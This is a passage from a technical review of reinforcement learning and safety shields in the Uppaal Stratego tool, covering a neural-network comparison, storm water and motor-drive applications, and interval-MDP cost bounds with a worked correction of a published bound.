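Eilertsen made the comparison with neural networks that was missing from the 2019 paper. He added a deep Q-network to Stratego, which uses a neural network instead of the partition to estimate each action's Q-value from the state. The program stores past steps and trains the network on small random samples of them. Eilertsen tried many settings with 250 runs each, kept the best one for each of three model families, and compared the three networks with Stratego's Q-learning over 25 repetitions.

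His figures also serve as a replication of the 2019 results for Q-learning. For one, two and three balls he obtained medians of 39.7, 80.2 and 136.8 at 10,000 runs, close to the original 40, 76 and 128. The comparison at that budget came out as follows:

| Model | Q-learning | Best of three networks |
|---|---|---|
| One ball | 39.7 | 452.4 |
| Two balls | 80.2 | 374.3 |
| Three balls | 136.8 | 325.9 |
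| Floor heating 1–5 | 280.7 | 279.9 |
| Floor heating 6–11 | 286.9 | 392.1 |
| Highway, three cars | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Highway, four cars, overtaking 3 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| Highway, four cars, overtaking 5 | 28.4 | 9.5 |

In the ball example, the best network did only slightly better than always hitting, or even worse. On the three-car highway, it finished level with Q-learning but learned much faster. After 500 runs, its median was 10.1, against 71.1 for Q-learning. The D-algorithms had also reached 10 after 500 runs in 2019. Boxes in 18 dimensions may need many runs before they are fine enough.

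The networks' results also depended on when training stopped. Eilertsen tested five overtaking scenarios with four cars. After 5,000 runs, the best network had a lower median than Q-learning in three of them, but in only one after 10,000. With one ball, the best network's median worsened from 108.5 at 1,000 runs to 452.4 at 10,000. Eilertsen attributes such declines to the memory, where newer and more uniform steps replace the varied early ones as the network explores less, so the network loses what it learned from them.

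He added one artificial problem, XOR, on which partitions do badly. The right answer depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ. A network solved it within 250 runs, while Q-learning needed 5,000. The delay comes from the 2019 split test. Cutting the state space along either input leaves the same mix of costs in both halves, so the test finds no difference until chance produces one. A second cut can separate right answers from wrong ones only after that first cut. The same can happen in any model where two variables matter only in combination.

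Eilertsen's results do not settle whether partitions are better than networks in general. He used a discount factor of 0.9 per decision, and his ball model makes one decision every 0.3 seconds, so a penalty six seconds ahead counts for only 12 per cent of its size. This makes it much harder to learn to avoid fatal mistakes, which can come several bounces before the ball dies. He also chose the settings with a budget of 250 runs and kept them for budgets 40 times as large. A network with a higher discount factor and a better memory might do much better on the ball.

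### Storm water and industrial drives

Most applications have compared the method with a fixed rule or random choice. Goorden and colleagues used Q-learning in Stratego for a storm water pond south of Aarhus in Denmark. They simulated three days with five periods of rain, based on weather records from September 2019 with 10 per cent uncertainty added. The controller could set the outlet valve to one of three positions every hour, whereas the existing outlet has a fixed flow.

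When the water started at 100 cm, the pond overflowed in one of ten simulated runs with the fixed outlet. The learned controller prevented overflow in all ten, but its pollution measure was 22 per cent higher because keeping the water low gave particles less time to settle. When the water started at 0 cm, the controller lowered the pollution measure by 18 per cent. For a start at 150 cm, Stratego reported that no safe strategy existed, and Goorden and colleagues suggest using this result as a flood warning. Ten runs without an overflow are weak evidence on their own, since a controller that fails in one run out of ten would pass this test about 35 per cent of the time.

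The industrial example is less informative about learning than a reader might assume from its numbers. *Safe Failure Fraction Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (Hasrat, Kang and Graulund, 2025) models a motor drive made by the Danish company Danfoss. The drive's diagnostic unit must detect at least 90 per cent of dangerous faults. In a simulation without a learned strategy, it detected 185 faults and missed 196, a detection rate of 48.5 per cent. With a strategy from Q-learning, it detected 290 and missed 29, or 90.9 per cent.

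In this model, however, a variable is simply set to "found" or "missed" when a fault occurs, with no sensors or test signals involved. The value is random before learning and chosen by the strategy afterwards. A strategy that always chose "found" would detect every fault, but Hasrat and colleagues had Stratego minimize the absolute difference between the detection rate and 90 per cent, which explains why the result is so close to 90. The experiment confirms that Q-learning can steer a simulated quantity to a target, but it gives engineers no method for detecting more faults in a drive.

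## What is guaranteed about cost and safety

In 2019, Jaeger and colleagues proved two theorems about how closely a partition can bound the optimal cost. Neither theorem directly addresses safety, which the Aalborg group took up in later work on shields. A shield is a rule that allows, in each state, only actions after which safety can still be maintained.

### From regions to cost bounds

An algorithm that treats a region as a single state ignores the differences between the states inside it. An interval MDP keeps track of these differences. It is a finite MDP that gives ranges, not single values, for its transition probabilities and costs. For a step from region $\nu$ to region $\nu'$ under action $a$, the probability range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any state in $\nu$ produces:

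$$\Bigl[\;\inf_{s\in\nu}\int_{\nu'}T(s,a)(t)\,dt,\;\;\sup_{s\in\nu}\int_{\nu'}T(s,a)(t)\,dt\;\Bigr] .$$

The cost range likewise covers every pair of a state in $\nu$ and a state in $\nu'$. No region may contain both goal states and other states.

The lower expected cost of a region assumes that everything within these ranges turns out in the controller's favour. It is zero in goal regions, and elsewhere it is the least solution of

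$$E^{\min}(\nu)=\min_{a}\;\inf_{p}\;\sum_{\nu'}p(\nu')\,\bigl(C^{\inf}(\nu,a,\nu')+E^{\min}(\nu')\bigr) ,$$

where $p$ runs over all probability distributions that fit the ranges and $C^{\inf}$ is the lowest step cost. For the upper expected cost $E^{\max}$, the highest values replace the lowest ones. The controller still picks the best action, but an imagined opponent then picks the worst probabilities and costs that the ranges allow.

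By Theorem 1, the optimal expected cost from any state lies between the lower and upper expected costs of its region. Splitting regions can tighten these bounds but never loosen them.

### The bounds for the one-clock model

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the clock that action $a$ resets for free and action $b$ leaves alone at a cost of 15. They use the regions [0, 5], (5, 9] and (9, 10], the last of which is the goal. Each entry below gives the probability of a step and then its cost:

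| Action and starting region | To [0, 5] | To (5, 9] | To (9, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, from either region | 1/2; 0 to 10 | 2/5; 10 to 18 | 1/10; 18 to 20 |
| $b$, from [0, 5] | 0 to 1/2; 15 to 25 | 2/5 to 4/5; 15 to 33 | 1/10 to 1/5; 23 to 35 |
| $b$, from (5, 9] | impossible | 0 to 4/5; 15 to 23 | 1/5 to 1; 15 to 25 |

Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the lower costs of [0, 5] and (5, 9]. In (5, 9], the best case is that $b$ leads straight to the goal for 15, so $L_2 = 15$. In [0, 5], the best action is $a$, which gives

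$$L_1 = \tfrac12 L_1 + \tfrac25(10+15) + \tfrac1{10}\cdot 18, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_1 = 23.6 .$$

For the upper costs $U_1$ and $U_2$, the opponent keeps the clock in (5, 9] as often as the range allows:

$$U_2 = \tfrac45(23+U_2) + \tfrac15\cdot 25, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U_2 = 117 ,$$

$$U_1 = \tfrac12(10+U_1) + \tfrac25(18+117) + \tfrac1{10}\cdot 20, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U_1 = 122 .$$

The published upper bound is 152, but it should be 122. The value 152 results from choosing $b$ in both regions, the strategy that Jaeger and colleagues give. However, their equations take the minimum over the actions, and $a$ is better in the first region. The published bound is still valid, but looser than necessary.

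The true optimum, about 48.14, lies well inside the range from 23.6 to 122. The upper bound is so high because the opponent may choose a new state within the region at every step. The probability of staying in (5, 9] is 4/5 only when the clock is just above 5. In the real model, $b$ never moves the clock back, so this probability falls with every step, but the opponent can use 4/5 each time. Splitting (5, 9] at 7 limits the opponent's choice, and solving the same equations for the finer partition gives bounds of about 29.7 and 80.7.

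With the corrected upper bound, both calculations on the coarse partition give the same strategy, $a$ up to 5 and $b$ after that, which happens to be the exact optimum. Such agreement does not prove a strategy optimal. If the boundary were at 6, both calculations would give a switch at 6, although 5 is better.

### Whether the bounds meet

Theorem 2 shows that both bounds converge to the optimal cost as the regions shrink towards points, provided that every run ends after at most $N$ steps and the transition density and the cost are continuous. The proof works backwards from the last step. When no steps remain, the remaining cost is zero, so the bounds agree. One step earlier, all states in a small region have similar transition probabilities and costs, so the bounds are close. Each further step back adds a small error. For a fixed number of steps, small enough regions keep the total error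 below any chosen limit. This argument fails if runs can be arbitrarily long, because the errors may keep adding up.

The theorem assumes exact ranges and a partition whose largest region shrinks to zero in size, so it does not cover the learning algorithms. These have only samples and may never split a region that runs rarely visit. Jaeger and colleagues leave open whether their online splitting converges.

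"Teaching Stratego to Play Ball" also states that all its test models meet the conditions of Theorem 2, since every simulation stops at a finite horizon. A finite horizon satisfies the limit on steps but not the continuity condition. Between bounces, a ball that the piston does not hit moves deterministically, so its next state is a single point and has no density. The ball model also has a sharp threshold at the minimum hitting height. The house heating model has no density either, because it contains no randomness. Even the one-clock model fails the condition if it is read literally, because the density for $b$ jumps from zero to a positive value at the current clock reading.

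In 2020, Jaeger and colleagues replaced this condition with a more suitable one. It requires nearby states to have next-state distributions that are close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. The one-clock model meets this condition outside the goal region. After action $b$, for example, the distributions for clock readings of 5 and 5.01 differ by only 0.002. The flying ball still does not meet it, because each next-state distribution is a single point, and the total variation distance between two different points is 1 however close they are. For models like this one, the lower and upper bounds remain correct, but the theorem does not guarantee that they meet.

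The new theorem is also stronger than the 2019 version, which applied only to processes that end within $N$ steps. For any strategy defined on a fine enough partition, the opponent can change the expected cost of the first $N$ steps only slightly, even if the process continues after that. Jaeger and colleagues conjecture that the bounds on the total cost also meet when there is no time limit.

No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) studies a related question, but for finite horizons and for the probability of meeting a specification instead of the expected cost. It proves convergence for set-valued MDPs, which assign a probability to a set of possible next regions. Interval MDPs have no such guarantee if their probability ranges are computed from reachable sets, as is common for nonlinear systems.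 This does not contradict the 2019 theorem, which assumes the exact lowest and highest probabilities. But when the ranges are computed from reachable sets, splitting regions further may not close the gap between the bounds.

### Checking a learned strategy against the bounds

In their 2020 study, Jaeger and colleagues also used the bounds to examine the costs Stratego had learned for the walker who must cross a line in time. They looked at the results after 27 and 205 refinements of the partition, with 100 runs added before each refinement. The learned costs broadly followed the bounds but sometimes fell outside them. The authors attribute this to random sampling, which may not produce representative data for every region.

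A learned cost below the lower bound must be wrong, since no strategy can achieve a cost that low. A learned cost above the upper bound could be a bad estimate or a correct estimate for a bad strategy.

The bounds could also replace learning, but only for some models. Learning needs only simulated runs, while calculating the bounds requires a full description of the system and an opponent whose choice is easy to compute. The calculation also gives a clear recommendation only where the lower and upper bounds lead to the same action.

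*Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) proves that Q-learning on a fixed grid converges to within a preset error of the best possible probability of meeting a specification. The guarantee holds if the horizon is finite and there is a known limit on how fast the transition probabilities change with the state.

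### Why a penalty does not make the ball safe

Stratego's first stage cannot rule out unsafe actions for the ball, because height and velocity do not behave like clocks. Only the penalty of 1,000 discourages them, and in 2023 Brorholt and colleagues found that the strategy learned with this penalty is not safe.

Minimizing expected cost does not guarantee safety. With a penalty of 1,000, a 0.1 per cent risk of incurring it adds 1 to the expected cost, so taking that risk to save two hits lowers the total. Brorholt and colleagues tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on five models. Higher penalties made the strategies safer but did not guarantee safety. Strategies learned with low penalties had the lowest operating costs but broke the safety rules.

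### Computing a shield

A shield separates safety from cost. Brorholt and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Divide the state space into a grid of equal cells. For the ball, a grid over height and velocity is enough.
2. Mark every cell that contains an unsafe state as unsafe.
3. For each cell and action, find all the cells that the system can reach by the next decision.
4. Mark a cell as unsafe if every action in it can lead to an unsafe cell. Repeat this until no more cells change.
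5. In each remaining cell, allow only the actions that cannot lead to an unsafe cell.

If the third step is exact, a controller that starts in a safe cell and obeys the shield can never reach an unsafe state. The shield covers every possible outcome, however unlikely, so computing it does not require the probabilities. But with a coarse grid, the method can find no safe cells even if a safe strategy exists.

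For general hybrid systems, the third step is undecidable, so Brorholt and colleagues approximate it by simulation. They place $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell (16 points for the ball if $n = 4$) and simulate each point for one control period of 0.1 seconds. They count the cells where these simulations end as reachable. For random events, they either sample the random value like an extra dimension or use the worst case, such as the bounce that loses the most speed. The method can miss a reachable cell, and the shield may then allow an action it should block.

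In tests with a controller that chose randomly among the permitted actions, a shield with cells of width 0.02 and $n = 2$ allowed an unsafe run. With $n = 4$, none of a million runs was unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues used random choices because a learned controller may avoid danger by itself and so barely test the shield.

A shield for the ball can be made safe by construction, but this takes far more computation than sampling. The program JuliaReach calculates a set guaranteed to contain all reachable states. With cells of width 0.01, producing a shield this way took 41 hours, while sampling with $n = 4$ took 19 minutes. The two shields largely agreed. At width 0.02, JuliaReach could not establish that a safe strategy exists.

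### Learning under the shield

A shield can restrict the controller during learning or correct it only afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues found that learning under the shield gave better results. A controller that learns without a shield may come to rely on actions that the shield later blocks, and its cost estimates don't account for how these corrections disrupt its plan. Under the shield, the controller finds the best strategy among the permitted ones and wastes no runs exploring unsafe behaviour.

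The difference was large in a cruise control model, in which a car must follow another as closely as possible without crashing. Learning under the shield led to a cost of 6,912. Adding the shield only after learning led to a cost of 11,371 when it replaced each forbidden action with a random permitted one. Optimizing these replacements for cost lowered this only to 10,768.

### Fewer cells through a change of coordinates

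The ball needs a fine grid because its path is a curve in the plane of height and velocity, so it cuts across the cells. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, replaced height with mechanical energy. For a ball of mass 1, this is

$$E_m = 9.81\,p + \tfrac12 v^2 .$$

Energy stays constant in free flight and changes only when the ball bounces or the piston hits it. The ball can still reach the hitting height of 4 m only if its energy is at least 39.2. The grid keeps velocity as its other dimension because energy and height together do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

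The change of coordinates reduced the grid from 520,000 cells to 650, and the program computed the shield in 1.3 seconds. Safety in the new coordinates guarantees safety in the original ones, provided that the program finds all reachable cells. With the smaller shield, the learned strategy had a cost of 36.6, compared with 37.6 under the ordinary shield and 39.9 without one. The drawback is that someone has to find suitable coordinates. For the ball they came from physics, but for a pole balanced on a cart they had to be derived from a rough first calculation.

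### Uppaal Coshy

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds the sampling method into Uppaal, so that a user can compute a shield and learn under it with a few queries. Its ball example uses a grid of 1,430,000 cells, with 1,300 steps of velocity, 550 of height and two locations (in the air or stopped). Computing the shield took 218 seconds. A second program then merged neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions, which left 2,972 regions and did not change what the shield allows. A compact shield is important for embedded controllers with little memory. With energy as a coordinate, the grid had 1,300 cells, which merging reduced to 79 regions.

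When Stratego learned without a shield and without a penalty for losing the ball, hits were the only cost, so it learned never to hit. The ball stopped in all 10,000 test runs. Under the shield, the learned strategy had an average cost of 34.6, with a margin of 0.6, and the ball never stopped in 10,000 runs.

These runs are statistical evidence of safety, not a proof. With 99 per cent confidence, the probability of losing the ball in a two-minute run is between 0 and 0.00053. At the upper end, a controller playing continuously would lose at least one ball on about a third of days.

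The shield also relies on approximations. Coshy draws random outcomes from their distribution instead of covering them systematically, so it can miss rare ones. The user can have it repeat each simulation, but the ball example ran only one simulation per point. The shield here also assumes that every state beyond the edge of the grid is safe, which is plausible for a ball that is too fast or too high. Coshy can instead treat such states as unsafe, and the shield then forbids hitting a ball that is already very fast.

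### Shields that allow some risk

Absolute shields can be too restrictive when almost every action carries a small risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that limits the probability of an accident within the next $h$ steps. The method applies to finite MDPs where the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. As the controller learns, the program estimates an interval MDP from the observed transitions and recomputes the shield. The probability ranges in this MDP reflect a lack of data rather than differences between the states of a region, and they narrow as more data come in.

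Suppose the estimated risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. Allowing the action produces the data needed for a better estimate but exposes the controller to more danger while it learns. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those that are close to the safest one available. The shield also does not count risks already taken, so the total risk over a long run can exceed the limit.
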